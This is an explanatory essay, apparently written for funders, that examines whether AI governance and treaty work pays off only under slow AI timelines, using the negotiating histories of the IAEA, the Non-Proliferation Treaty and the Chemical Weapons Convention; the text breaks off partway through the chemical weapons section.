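# Treaty lead times and whether AI governance work pays off only if AI progress is slow

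## What is the argument from treaty lead times?

AI governance means making rules for how people develop and use artificial intelligence, from company policies and national laws to international treaties. Governments have used treaties to control dangerous technologies before. The Non-Proliferation Treaty limits the spread of nuclear weapons, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check for cheating. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapon, and the Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Each took years to negotiate and make work, and some took decades.

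That record matters to funders who worry about advanced AI. They can pay now for groundwork towards an international agreement, or for work that could produce results sooner, such as safety research at an AI company. If the treaty takes fifteen years and the technology arrives in five, the groundwork looks like a waste. Some people who plan AI safety funding draw that conclusion and treat governance work as worthwhile only if AI progress is slow.

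Transformative AI means AI capable enough to change civilisation. The philosopher Toby Ord gives some rough markers in *Broad Timelines*, an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. By these markers, AI is transformative if it could take over from humanity were it misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord chose this threshold with planners in mind, since people mostly want their plans to pay off before it and he expects heavy disruption for plans that mature later.

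An AI timeline is a probability distribution over when transformative AI will arrive. People often quote a single year instead, usually the median, which hides how uncertain most of them are. For planning, three scenarios are enough. Transformative AI arrives before 2030 in a fast world, between 2030 and 2040 in a middle world, and after 2040 in a slow world. Nobody knows which one we live in, so a sensible funder puts some probability on each.

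The date when advanced AI arrives is separate from the speed of change afterwards, which researchers call takeoff. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) works with a scenario in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field in 18 months, with half of that progress in the last three months. Those 18 months could begin in 2028 or in 2045. Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), still expect late arrival and slow takeoff to go together, partly because whatever makes each step of progress hard would both delay arrival and slow takeoff. Takeoff speed matters for treaties because a slow takeoff gives governments warning and some time to act on it.

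### The argument in four steps

Written out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Effective AI governance needs treaties and international institutions.
2. Treaties and international institutions take a decade or more.
3. They help only if they work before transformative AI arrives.
4. So governance money pays off only in slow worlds.

The conclusion depends heavily on the exact lead time. If a treaty takes ten years, counting from the end of 2026, it would be operating by the end of 2036. That is too late for every fast world but in time for the last few years of the middle one. The conclusion holds exactly as stated only if the lead time is about fourteen years.

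The clearest case for needing treaties is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft agreement to halt work towards AI far beyond human ability. Its argument rests on the view that nobody, including regulators and standards bodies, knows how to align such systems. If that is right, a national licensing office cannot make them safe, and each state that holds back will want assurance that the others have no secret project. Someone who thinks that company practice, or the law of the one or two countries with leading labs, can deal with most of the danger will reject the claim that treaties are needed. The relevant evidence is what domestic laws, technical standards and company commitments can achieve without a treaty.

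The claim that treaties take a decade or more can be checked against history and statistics. The nuclear, chemical and ozone agreements are the famous cases, and data on treaties in general show whether they are typical. Crises show whether governments can move faster, and the diplomatic record on AI shows how fast they are moving now. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of ways to check that states keep their promises about AI, already gives some reason to doubt the claim. It estimates that a government that made verification a priority could have minimal mechanisms in months and more robust ones in a few years. It also recommends starting early, because some mechanisms require steps that must be done in sequence, and extra money later would not make up for the lost years.

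The third premise is weak because it treats the arrival of dangerous AI as a fixed deadline, when some proposed treaties are meant to delay it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote the scenario *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Gan, the two countries agree in 2029, pause development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. AI passes Ord's threshold well before the pause ends, and the agreement remains useful. So "before transformative AI arrives" is too strict a test for this kind of treaty, though the parties still have to reach their deal early.

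A treaty may deliver less delay than its parties want. Gan models a pause between two rivals whose stocks of chips keep growing while it lasts. A country that cheats late in the pause therefore needs less time to reach the frozen frontier than one that cheats early, which leaves the other side less time to respond. In the worked example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.74 months two years in. At month 18.9, the catch-up time falls below about 6.9 months, and deterring a breakout then takes more monitoring than the agreement is worth to the parties. Halving the cost of monitoring moves that point to month 31.8, still well short of the five-year pause in *AI 2040*. The payoffs are assumptions and the calibration is illustrative, so the mechanism deserves more weight than the exact months, which deserve little. It means that the delay a treaty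 can deliver depends partly on the quality of verification, which in turn depends on preparation.

That leaves the conclusion. Even if treaties are slow, "governance money" covers a good deal besides treaties, and some of it may pay off earlier. The word "only" also does more work than the premises can support. Suppose a grant needs *L* years to have its effect, and *T* is the unknown number of years until transformative AI. The grant's expected worth is roughly

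P(*T* > *L*) × *V*,

where *V* is what the grant achieves if it comes in time. A long lead time shrinks the probability without making it zero, and a large *V* can make up for a small probability. What bears on this last step, then, is the spread of current forecasts, together with leverage: how much good a given effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be the true one.

### What counts as the lead time of a treaty

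How long a treaty takes depends on which stages mark the start and the end. A treaty usually begins as a proposal from a government, a scientist or a campaign, with no legal standing. Formal negotiation starts when states send delegates to draft a text, and ends when they adopt one. States then sign the treaty, but this is usually not the final step. The IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains that where a treaty requires ratification, signature does not bind the state to the treaty. It shows willingness to continue, and obliges the state in good faith to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

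Ratification is the act by which a state accepts a treaty as binding. The gap between signature and ratification gives governments time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. Even after a state ratifies, the treaty may not yet be in force. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a treaty usually enters into force once a fixed number of states have consented. Sometimes a particular category of states must be among them, and sometimes a further waiting period has to pass. Even undramatic treaties can take years to enter into force. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which contains the rules for treaties themselves, dates from 1969 but did not enter into force until January 1980.

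A treaty in force still needs people who can check that states comply. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model text for an AI agreement, points out that states settled the details of Non-Proliferation Treaty inspections separately from the treaty itself. The first working inspection is therefore its own milestone. The last stage is a measurable effect, such as fewer weapons or less of a banned chemical in the air.

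The lead time of the Chemical Weapons Convention depends heavily on which stages are counted. The United Nations (2022) says that negotiations began in 1980 and that the convention opened for signature "more than a decade" later, in January 1993. The Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST), which collects the recollections of American diplomats, says the negotiations lasted nearly 20 years. The convention entered into force on 29 April 1997. By May 2022, it had led to the verified destruction of 99% of declared stockpiles, according to the OPCW (2022), which implements the convention.

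| Clock starts | Clock stops | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Signature, 1993 | Entry into force, 1997 | about 4 |
| Negotiations, dated from 1980 | Signature, 1993 | about 13 |
| Negotiations, dated from 1980 | Entry into force, 1997 | about 17 |
| Negotiations, on the longer count | Signature, 1993 | nearly 20 |
| Negotiations, dated from 1980 | 99% of declared stockpiles destroyed, 2022 | about 42 |

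Every row is true of the same treaty, so an optimist can quote a lead time of four years and a pessimist one of forty-two. For a funder, the right period runs from when the money goes in to when the agreement first changes what states or companies do, whether or not either date coincides with a ceremony. People had published full draft texts for an AI agreement by 2025, so a grant made at the end of 2026 does not start from the first proposal.

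States can also skip some of the slow stages. The United Nations guide lists several instruments that need no ratification, including the memorandum of understanding and the exchange of notes, which governments sometimes choose to avoid a vote in the legislature. Parties can agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. Two states can bring a bilateral treaty into force on the day the second one signs, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats the United States and China as the two indispensable parties. But the simpler instruments are mostly used for routine business, and neither country is likely to accept a serious limit on its AI industry through an exchange of notes.

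### People who have reasoned this way

*AGI Timelines in Governance* (simeon_c, 2022) contains an early and unusually explicit version of the argument. Siméon Campos posted it in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. It sorts governance strategies by whether artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people in all areas) arrives before or after 2030. "Governments are slow, and the policy cycle is long," Campos wrote. He argued that strong national measures, such as forcing labs to cut their most advanced models off from outside networks during training, would need a major shift in public opinion, which would probably take more than seven years. He put a 70% probability on national policy having no strong positive effects if AGI arrived before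 2030.

The post therefore advised people who expected AGI before 2030 to work on the internal governance of AI companies and "beware of large-scale coordination efforts". It said that people who expected AGI later had more reason to work with national governments. The post also attached percentages to these recommendations, including 80% for the warning about coordination, but they measured only confidence that the advice suited one timeline better than the other. The commenter Misha Yagudin complained that they did not show how much better.

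The post gave no data for the seven-year figure and did not measure how long any treaty took. In it, simeon_c also wrote that anyone whose plan for a pre-2030 world relied on large-scale coordination should probably start on it within the next few years, which is in tension with the four-step argument. A long lead time can be a reason to begin a project at once if it could still finish in time, or to give up on it if it could not.

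Two objections from the replies have lasted. alexrjl argued that nobody should plan around "a timeline" when the uncertainty is so wide, since moving the median by two years changes the probability for any given year by only a few percentage points. simeon_c agreed about large funders and wanted them to hedge towards long timelines, but thought that individuals and single organisations did better to pick a date and work towards it. That is a large concession on the question of what funders should do. Haydn Belfield doubted that governments would stay out of AI. He pointed out that private firms build many cyber weapons, yet states fund, regulate and direct much of that work, and he expected something similar with AI. simeon_c answered that when a subject draws wide public attention, national governments tend to do the least that will satisfy voters.

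Governments have since begun talks on AI. In May 2026 the leaders of China and the United States agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from CISS, Tsinghua University's security centre. In July the United Nations opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Both came within four years of the post. Belfield looks right that states would want a say, but talks fall far short of the strong measures that simeon_c doubted would come before 2030.

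People were still making this argument in 2026. In their Forethought note, MacAskill and Taylor describe a future in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, and they assume that no binding international agreement on transformative AI will exist by then. In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney gives as one reason to plan for longer timelines that some work succeeds only when many things happen in series, such as "some types of international agreements, perhaps". He is right to hedge, since he does not measure how long any such agreement takes.

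The argument also matters to donors deciding whether their money does more good if AI progress is fast or slow. If governance grants pay off only when progress is slow, a donor who thinks most of the danger comes from fast progress should fund something else. MacAskill and Taylor find that funding against AI takeover probably does the most good if AI research is automated nearer 2035 than 2027. A donor who agrees needs to know whether a treaty could be working by then.

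## How long did the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty take?

A donor who wants a working AI treaty by 2035 has eight or nine years from the end of 2026. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) legally existed about three years and eight months after the first American proposal for it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took more than eleven years from the first Irish proposal to entry into force, and the inspection agreements covering West Germany, Italy and Japan started only in 1977. People who propose an "IAEA for AI" usually picture the finished institution, so it matters how much of the delay was unavoidable.

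*History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, by David Fischer, is the fullest account of those years. Fischer helped negotiate the agency's statute and then worked there until 1981. He wrote the book for the agency's fortieth anniversary but is frank about its failures.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946 to 1949

The first attempt at international nuclear control failed. In January 1946, five months after Hiroshima, the United Nations General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission in its first resolution. In June, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the US plan to the commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity and control the supply of uranium. It would also punish violators, and no country could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system worked.

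Six days later Andrei Gromyko, speaking for the Soviet Union, proposed the same steps in the opposite order. States would ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months, and only then discuss controls. The commission met 200 times and stopped work at the end of 1949. By then the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, which many American officials had expected to take as long as 20 years.

An American committee took only about three months to work out the technical basis of the plan. The delay arose because Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb and had no intention of stopping while the Americans kept theirs. The Americans were hardly more flexible. In 1946, while the talks were going on, Congress passed a law that barred the sharing of nuclear know-how.

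In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed national reporting and international inspection of nuclear programmes. Fischer compares this system to the one states accepted in the Non-Proliferation Treaty twenty years later. A big difference was that inspectors would also have visited American and Soviet plants. The United States and its allies rejected the controls as too weak. So diplomats had a rough version of the eventual system by 1947 but lacked two governments willing to accept it.

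Nuclear diplomacy produced no agreement from 1946 to 1949, and histories of successful treaties tend to leave those years out. A forecaster who does the same will underestimate how long nuclear diplomacy took.

### Founding the IAEA, 1953 to 1957

On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a much smaller plan than Baruch's to the United Nations. The nuclear powers would give part of their uranium and fissile material (the kind that can fuel a reactor or a bomb) to a new agency, which would distribute it for electricity, medicine and farming. Eisenhower hoped his plan would not fail as Baruch's had. He said it could start without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" that came with any complete system of worldwide inspection.

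Diplomatic notes took up most of the next nineteen months. The State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations*, a declassified internal account, lists them by date. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles gave the Soviet ambassador a first note on 11 January 1954. The Soviet government agreed to talk, provided that every second meeting dealt with a ban on the use of nuclear weapons. On 19 March the Americans sent an outline of the agency. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, largely ignored it in his April reply and demanded the ban first. His government next replied in late September, after what Dulles called five months of silence.

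In November the Soviet Union dropped its demand that the ban come first. The Americans did not reply until mid-April 1955. On 18 July the Soviet government agreed to join the negotiations and offered 50 kilograms of fissile material. Fischer thinks such an agreement would have been inconceivable in the last years of Stalin, who died in March 1953.

The United States had already decided in the summer of 1954 to go ahead without the Soviet Union if necessary, and early in 1955 it began drafting a statute with a small group of allies and uranium producers. The chief American negotiator, Morehead Patterson, kept the text to a broad framework and left troublesome details, including the location of the headquarters, for the agency to settle later. As a result, the Americans could hand over a complete draft eleven days after the Soviet government changed its position in July.

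The rest went quickly. The drafting group expanded to include the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil, and revised the statute in eight weeks in early 1956. Eighty-one states approved it unanimously that October, and it entered into force on 29 July 1957.

### Five years without an inspection

The new agency could do very little. Fischer wrote in *Looking back* (1987) that in 1957, and for several years afterwards, it had "no safeguards and nothing to safeguard". Safeguards are the inspections and accounting that check whether anyone diverts nuclear material to weapons. Eisenhower had also wanted the agency to draw down the American and Soviet stockpiles until neither side could launch a knockout blow, but nobody began that work. The United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20, but almost none of it ever moved to Vienna.

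The IAEA also had few customers, because nuclear power was further off than Eisenhower had thought and uranium turned out to be plentiful. Countries that did want a reactor could buy one directly from a superpower. By the end of 1959, the United States had signed nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries.

The IAEA's worst setback came in 1958, when the United States, its own founder, agreed to supply Euratom, the atomic energy community of six Western European states, and accepted Euratom's inspections in place of the IAEA's. Sterling Cole, the American who ran the IAEA, protested to Eisenhower. The American representative on its board warned that "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". The deal kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe for nearly twenty years. Since they would not be inspecting West Germany's nuclear industry, the one the Soviet Union feared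 most, the Soviets had little reason to help the IAEA build up its inspections.

The governments on the agency's board fought over almost everything. They held 25 meetings on whether to hire the first safeguards staff. India, with Soviet backing, proposed having no safeguards division for the time being, and lost by 17 votes to 6. Soviet representatives described safeguards as a spider's web that capitalists had spun to throttle the nuclear progress of poorer countries.

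Japan and Canada got around the deadlock when Japan asked the IAEA to apply safeguards to a research reactor and the three tons of Canadian uranium that fuelled it. The request forced the board to agree on some rules in 1959. The first general rules followed in January 1961 and covered only small reactors, those producing less than 100 megawatts of heat. Inspectors had to give a week's notice and travel by routes that the host government chose. They made their first inspection in 1962, more than eight years after Eisenhower's speech, at a small research reactor in Norway.

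Then in June 1963 the Soviet representative, Vassily Emelyanov, told a startled board that his country had always regarded safeguards as the agency's most important task. Bertrand Goldschmidt, France's long-serving representative, attributed the change to the thaw after the Cuban missile crisis, which also produced that year's partial test ban. Fischer also cites Soviet regret at having helped China towards a bomb, but he has no doubt that the underlying cause was West Germany's growing nuclear programme. Whichever explanation is right, nothing done in Vienna seems to have caused the change.

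Once both superpowers wanted inspections, the technical work moved fast. A working group rewrote the rules within a year, and the board gave the new system final approval in 1965. The board extended the system to cover reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel, in 1966 and fuel fabrication plants in 1968.

### Negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By then a separate negotiation, over a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, was nearing its end. Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, had first proposed such a treaty in October 1958. According to Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), a set of lecture notes, experts at the time worried about American plans to place nuclear weapons with West Germany and other NATO allies, and hardly thought about countries like North Korea or Iran. The weapons would be under "dual key" control, meaning both governments would have to agree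 before anyone could fire them.

*Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Ronan, 1961), an Irish diplomat's report home, describes the draft of Aiken's proposal that the delegation took to New York. States with nuclear weapons would promise not to give them away, and states without them would promise not to accept or make them and to allow inspection. These promises are very close to the core of the treaty that states signed in 1968.

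Ireland won a committee vote in 1958, a first General Assembly resolution in 1959 and unanimous approval on 4 December 1961. The major powers then negotiated for seven years, a former junior member of the Irish delegation recalls in The Irish Times' *How Ireland sowed seeds for nuclear disarmament*.

The main obstacle to a treaty was nuclear sharing in NATO, according to the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*. American planners wanted to reassure their allies with a Multilateral Force, a nuclear-armed fleet with NATO crews. At the disarmament talks in Geneva, Western delegates insisted that the fleet was compatible with the Irish resolution, and the Soviet delegate replied that it was not. The Soviet Union saw no purpose in a treaty that let West German officers near nuclear weapons.

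The United States proposed a draft treaty in August 1965, and the Soviet Union soon answered with a very different one. Negotiations advanced only after the Americans let the fleet idea lapse. Over the following months, the two sides agreed on wording that banned any transfer of nuclear weapons, or of control over them, but allowed American forces to keep the American weapons they already held in Europe. On 24 August 1967 the two governments together submitted a draft in Geneva, as the State Department's *Aide-Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* records.

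That draft left the article on inspections blank, and the Euratom deal of 1958 made it hard to agree on one. The Soviet Union wanted IAEA inspectors everywhere and regarded Euratom's system as a few NATO countries inspecting themselves. The Euratom states wanted to keep it. A declassified State Department history (2018) describes a Soviet compromise on 1 September, then objections from West Germany, Italy and Japan, five principles from Euratom and a new American proposal on 2 November. In the end, every state without nuclear weapons had to accept IAEA safeguards, but the Euratom members could negotiate their agreement with the agency jointly.

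States without nuclear weapons also wanted concessions in return, and they won a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament and assurances that the treaty would not keep civilian nuclear technology from them. The last Geneva session ran from 18 January to 14 March 1968, according to the arms control agency's history at the LBJ Presidential Library (2025). The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970, once the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other states had ratified it.

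Of the eleven years, Ireland spent about three persuading the United Nations to endorse the idea. The first American draft came nearly four years later, and the superpowers then needed two years to reconcile their positions. Negotiating the final text with the other countries took only ten months, about 7% of the total, and ratification took another twenty months.

### From signature to inspections

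Each state that joined the treaty without nuclear weapons had to conclude its own safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agency's existing rules did not fit because they covered single reactors or shipments, while the treaty covered all the nuclear material in a country. A committee open to every member state began work on a standard agreement in June 1970 and finished by 10 March 1971. Nine months was quick, given that 48 states took part and had disagreed widely at the start.

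The treaty's deadlines helped, because the first states to ratify had to open talks with the agency within 180 days and finish within another 18 months. Preparation had also started well before the treaty entered into force. From 1967 to 1969 the agency paid experts to work out how inspectors could follow nuclear material through a whole country's industry. They divided the industry into "material balance areas", zones where an inspector can compare what goes in with what comes out. In 1967 ten inspectors tried out the accounting at a reprocessing plant in New York State, where less than 0.3% of the material remained unaccounted for. The agency's staff also wrote a complete draft agreement and rehearsed the negotiation with Finland.

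The big industrial countries still did not hurry. West Germany and Italy, along with Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, refused to ratify until they knew exactly what inspections they would face. Euratom first proposed to do the inspections itself and let the IAEA make spot checks. The two sides signed a compromise in April 1973, and the five states ratified the treaty in May 1975. The safeguards agreement came into force in February 1977, because some of the states had to pass new laws first. Japan held out for equal treatment and got its agreement in December 1977.

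The system still had a serious gap, because on routine visits inspectors checked only the material that a government had declared, at points agreed in advance. In 1991, after the Gulf War, they found that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme, much of it with imported equipment. The IAEA's board did not approve a stronger model agreement, the Additional Protocol, until May 1997. It gives inspectors more information and access to places that a state has not declared, but each state had to accept it separately.

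### The nuclear lead times compared

| Agreement | Clock starts | Clock stops | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Eisenhower's speech, December 1953 | Statute approved, October 1956 | 2.9 |
| IAEA | Eisenhower's speech, December 1953 | Statute in force, July 1957 | 3.6 |
| IAEA | Eisenhower's speech, December 1953 | First inspection, 1962 | 8 to 9 |
| IAEA | Baruch Plan, June 1946 | Statute in force, July 1957 | 11.1 |
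| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Joint superpower draft, August 1967 | Signature, July 1968 | 0.9 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | First American draft, August 1965 | Signature, July 1968 | 2.9 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Irish proposal, October 1958 | Signature, July 1968 | 9.7 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Irish proposal, October 1958 | Entry into force, March 1970 | 11.4 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Irish proposal, October 1958 | Standard safeguards agreement, March 1971 | 12.4 |
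| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Irish proposal, October 1958 | Euratom safeguards in force, February 1977 | 18.3 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Irish proposal, October 1958 | Additional Protocol approved, May 1997 | 38.6 |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took about three years if measured from the first American draft to signature, or more than twelve if measured from Ireland's proposal to a usable inspection system. Historians seem to prefer the earlier starting point. For example, the volume on neutral states edited by Lottaz and Iwama covers the period from the Irish initiative of 1958 to signature ten years later.

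AI governance is closer to where non-proliferation stood in 1958, when Ireland raised the issue at the UN, than to where it stood in August 1965, when a superpower that wanted a treaty presented a draft. Full draft treaties for AI already exist, but researchers wrote them. AI governance is less far along than non-proliferation was even in 1958, because Ireland was a government with a vote.

### What happened while the talks went on

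One country had nuclear weapons when Baruch presented his plan, and three had them when Eisenhower spoke in 1953 and when Aiken made his proposal. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. Most analysts think Israel had built its first weapons by about 1967, though its government has never confirmed this. So two states, and probably a third, acquired nuclear weapons during the treaty's negotiation.

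Slow diplomacy does not explain all of that. France and China did not join the treaty until 1992, and Israel never has, so an earlier treaty would probably not have stopped them from building nuclear weapons.

Parts of the system also started working long before the whole was ready, which a funder would have missed by counting only from proposal to entry into force. In September 1963 the United States and Japan placed all the American-supplied reactors and fuel in Japan under IAEA safeguards. The United States then began to insist on IAEA inspections in new and amended export agreements outside Euratom. Nearly every customer objected, because they knew the American inspectors and not the IAEA's, but they depended on American fuel and gave way. By June 1970 the IAEA's board had approved safeguards agreements with 32 states, covering 68 research reactors and 10 power reactors. The treaty had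 entered into force only a few months earlier, and no state had yet concluded a safeguards agreement under it.

President Kennedy had warned that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states by the mid-1970s. India tested a device in 1974, Pakistan and North Korea followed much later, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. Scholars disagree about how much credit the treaty deserves for the number staying below Kennedy's range.

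Fischer argues that security needs, rather than export controls, determined which countries sought nuclear weapons. Many states that could build them are protected by an ally, or would be in more danger with a bomb than without one. Lawrence Scheinman, an American scholar whom Fischer quotes, considers the institution more important. He says the treaty's entry into force made the IAEA the keystone of the whole system.

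Others have argued that the IAEA's founding idea made things worse. The British writer Leonard Beaton wrote in 1966 that only a social psychologist could explain why the nuclear powers had tried to make the world safer by spreading the industry that produces bombs. Molotov had made much the same complaint to Dulles in the 1950s. Gerard Smith, then one of Dulles's advisers, later admitted that he had to explain to Dulles that Molotov understood the technology better. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that was not under IAEA safeguards. Fischer replies that the technology was going to spread anyway, and that the choice was whether it would spread with or without controls.

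Whether the treaty counts as a success also depends on what it is for, which is disputed. The FAS's *Fighting Proliferation* contrasts two readings. The first, the Irish bargain, is that the treaty benefits every state by reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war and of wars in which a small nuclear power draws in the large ones. The second is that most states gave up the bomb in exchange for technology and disarmament. Nine nuclear states is a decent result on the first reading, but on the second the nuclear powers have been behind on their obligations for half a century.

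States still argue about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its review conference ended in deadlock over Iran in May 2026, and the 2015 and 2022 conferences had also broken down over a single regional issue (Goodman 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*). Six months later, Khotcholava (2026, *The fault lines that persist six months on*) still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

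Counting nuclear-armed states does not show how much difference the treaty made. States that never wanted nuclear weapons had the least reason to stay out, so most members would have complied even if the treaty had no effect. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and Iraq and North Korea joined but violated it. Kennedy's figure does not help much either, because it was a warning and may have been too high.

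The behaviour of the hesitant states is better evidence. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, Australia's atomic energy officials were confident that they could build a weapon at short notice, and the prime minister opposed a 25-year commitment not to build one. West Germany remained undecided for months after the negotiations ended. Governments rarely hesitate this much over a promise that doesn't constrain them. This suggests that the treaty closed off a real option for at least a few capable countries, though American protection made the treaty easier for them to accept.

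### Could effort or money have made it faster?

More money or a bigger negotiating team could have done little to shorten the longest delays, because each ended when a superpower changed its position for its own strategic reasons. The Soviet Union blocked progress on the IAEA until 1955 and on safeguards until 1963, and the dispute over a proposed NATO nuclear fleet held up the Non-Proliferation Treaty until about 1966.

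Well-placed people tried to influence the superpowers early on. The physicist Niels Bohr urged President Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project, and Henry Stimson, the outgoing secretary of war, argued in September 1945 for approaching the Soviets directly. Both attempts failed. Fischer counts them among the missed chances to avoid an arms race but doubts that Stalin would have taken the offer.

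Ireland got further with a small foreign ministry, whose four years of work produced a unanimous resolution. Ronan reports that Aiken brought in extra staff for the mission in New York before one of the crucial sessions. The resolution recorded the central bargain and gave both superpowers a text to appeal to. It is hard to say how much time it saved, because neither superpower put forward a treaty for almost four years afterwards.

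Preparation made the clearest difference once the politics had changed. The Americans had a draft statute ready when the Soviet Union dropped its opposition in 1955, and the IAEA had a draft safeguards agreement ready when the treaty entered into force in 1970. Preparing the safeguards agreement was cheap. The IAEA's entire safeguards budget was $354,000 in 1965 and $1.27 million in 1970, though member states paid for most of the research. The agency took eight years from its founding, until 1965, to adopt its first extensive safeguards system. The much more demanding system for the treaty took about a year, partly because people had learned from the first and partly because the superpowers now agreed.

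Earlier technical work might have changed the politics a little. In the mid-1950s American officials seriously doubted that effective safeguards were possible. Some discussed tagging nuclear material with radioactive tracers, and estimates of how many inspectors a single plant would need were absurdly high. The United States accepted Euratom's inspections in 1958 partly because Euratom had a working system and the IAEA did not. If the IAEA had also had one, Cole would have had a better case to put to Eisenhower. He might well have lost anyway, because Eisenhower mainly wanted to bind West Germany to its neighbours.

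## Why did the chemical weapons ban take decades and the ozone treaty much less?

The nuclear agreements advanced when a superpower changed its position, and preparation saved time only after that. Two later treaties help test whether this pattern is specific to nuclear weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in April 1997, nearly 29 years after the Geneva disarmament conference put the subject on its agenda. Diplomats negotiated the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer in about nine months.

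The chemical weapons ban took about twice as long as the ozone treaty, measured from first serious attention to entry into force. Scientists warned about ozone depletion in 1974, and the protocol entered into force in January 1989, fourteen and a half years later. The nine-month figure for the ozone treaty covers only the final round of talks, so it makes the gap look larger than it is.

### Chemical weapons without urgency, 1968 to 1980

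The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war, but states could still make and store it. About 40 states joined with reservations, mostly to keep the right to retaliate in kind. By the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union had built up large stocks of nerve agents, which can kill within minutes. American use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam revived public attention to the subject. In August 1968 the Geneva conference put chemical weapons on its agenda, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists.

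Britain proposed banning biological weapons first because that looked easier than banning chemical weapons. The Soviet bloc and many non-aligned states wanted a single treaty for both. In March 1971 the Soviet bloc gave way, and states signed the Biological Weapons Convention thirteen months later. The convention committed them to keep negotiating on chemical weapons, and those talks took another twenty years.

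The biological and chemical weapons treaties are close to a natural experiment, because the same governments negotiated both in the same forum. The biological treaty, which had no inspectors, took about four years from the British proposal to signature, while the chemical treaty, which had some of the most intrusive inspections ever agreed, took more than twenty-four. The comparison isn't clean, because generals thought biological weapons too unpredictable to be much use, and the United States had renounced its own in 1969. The faster treaty was also weaker. The Soviet Union went on to run a large secret biological weapons programme in breach of it, and it still has no inspectors after a later attempt to add them failed.

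Western governments said that a chemical weapons ban needed inspections because the weapons were useful in battle, which gave countries a reason to cheat. UNIDIR's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), a guide from the UN's disarmament research institute that dates from about 1990, during the negotiations, treats that explanation with some scepticism. It notes that the armed forces valued these weapons and were reluctant to lose them. A government in no hurry to agree to a ban would have benefited from demanding inspections that Moscow was sure to refuse.

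Nobody pressed very hard for a ban for most of the 1970s. The conference had no working group on chemical weapons and discussed them in plenary meetings. Delegations still submitted about 60 working papers between 1972 and 1978, according to *Chemical Weapons in the Twentieth Century* by Ian Kenyon, who was deputy head of the British delegation in the last years of the talks. The papers included a Soviet draft treaty, adapted from the biological one, and a Japanese draft that would have banned some chemicals at once and added others as inspection methods improved.

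The superpowers agreed in 1974 to hold their own talks but did not start them until August 1976. The talks ended in July 1980 as relations worsened, without producing the joint draft the two governments had promised. The two sides had still settled a good deal of the eventual treaty, including declarations of stocks, controls on precursors (the ingredients of chemical weapons) and a ten-year period for destruction. They also agreed that a state could ask to inspect a suspicious site in another country, which could refuse.

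### The argument over inspection, 1980 to 1987

The UN dates the negotiations from 1980, when the Geneva conference finally set up a working group in March. The group had to move slowly because the conference met for only about six months a year and needed the consent of all 40 members for every decision. In 1984 the group received a mandate to negotiate a full treaty, except for its "final drafting". Most delegations wanted to remove the exception, but the United States refused without giving a public reason.

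In March 1984 the UN Secretary-General reported that investigators had confirmed the use of mustard gas and nerve agent in the Iran-Iraq War. Kenyon says the report gave the talks new urgency. A month later Vice President George Bush came to Geneva with a complete American draft. The Soviet Union dismissed it immediately, but the conference used its structure for what delegates called the "rolling text".

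The rolling text was a joint draft that negotiators updated at the end of each session. Wording that everyone accepted appeared without brackets. Where they disagreed, they put the competing versions in square brackets and recorded objections in footnotes. The draft was not binding, but it preserved the agreements already reached and showed which disputes remained.

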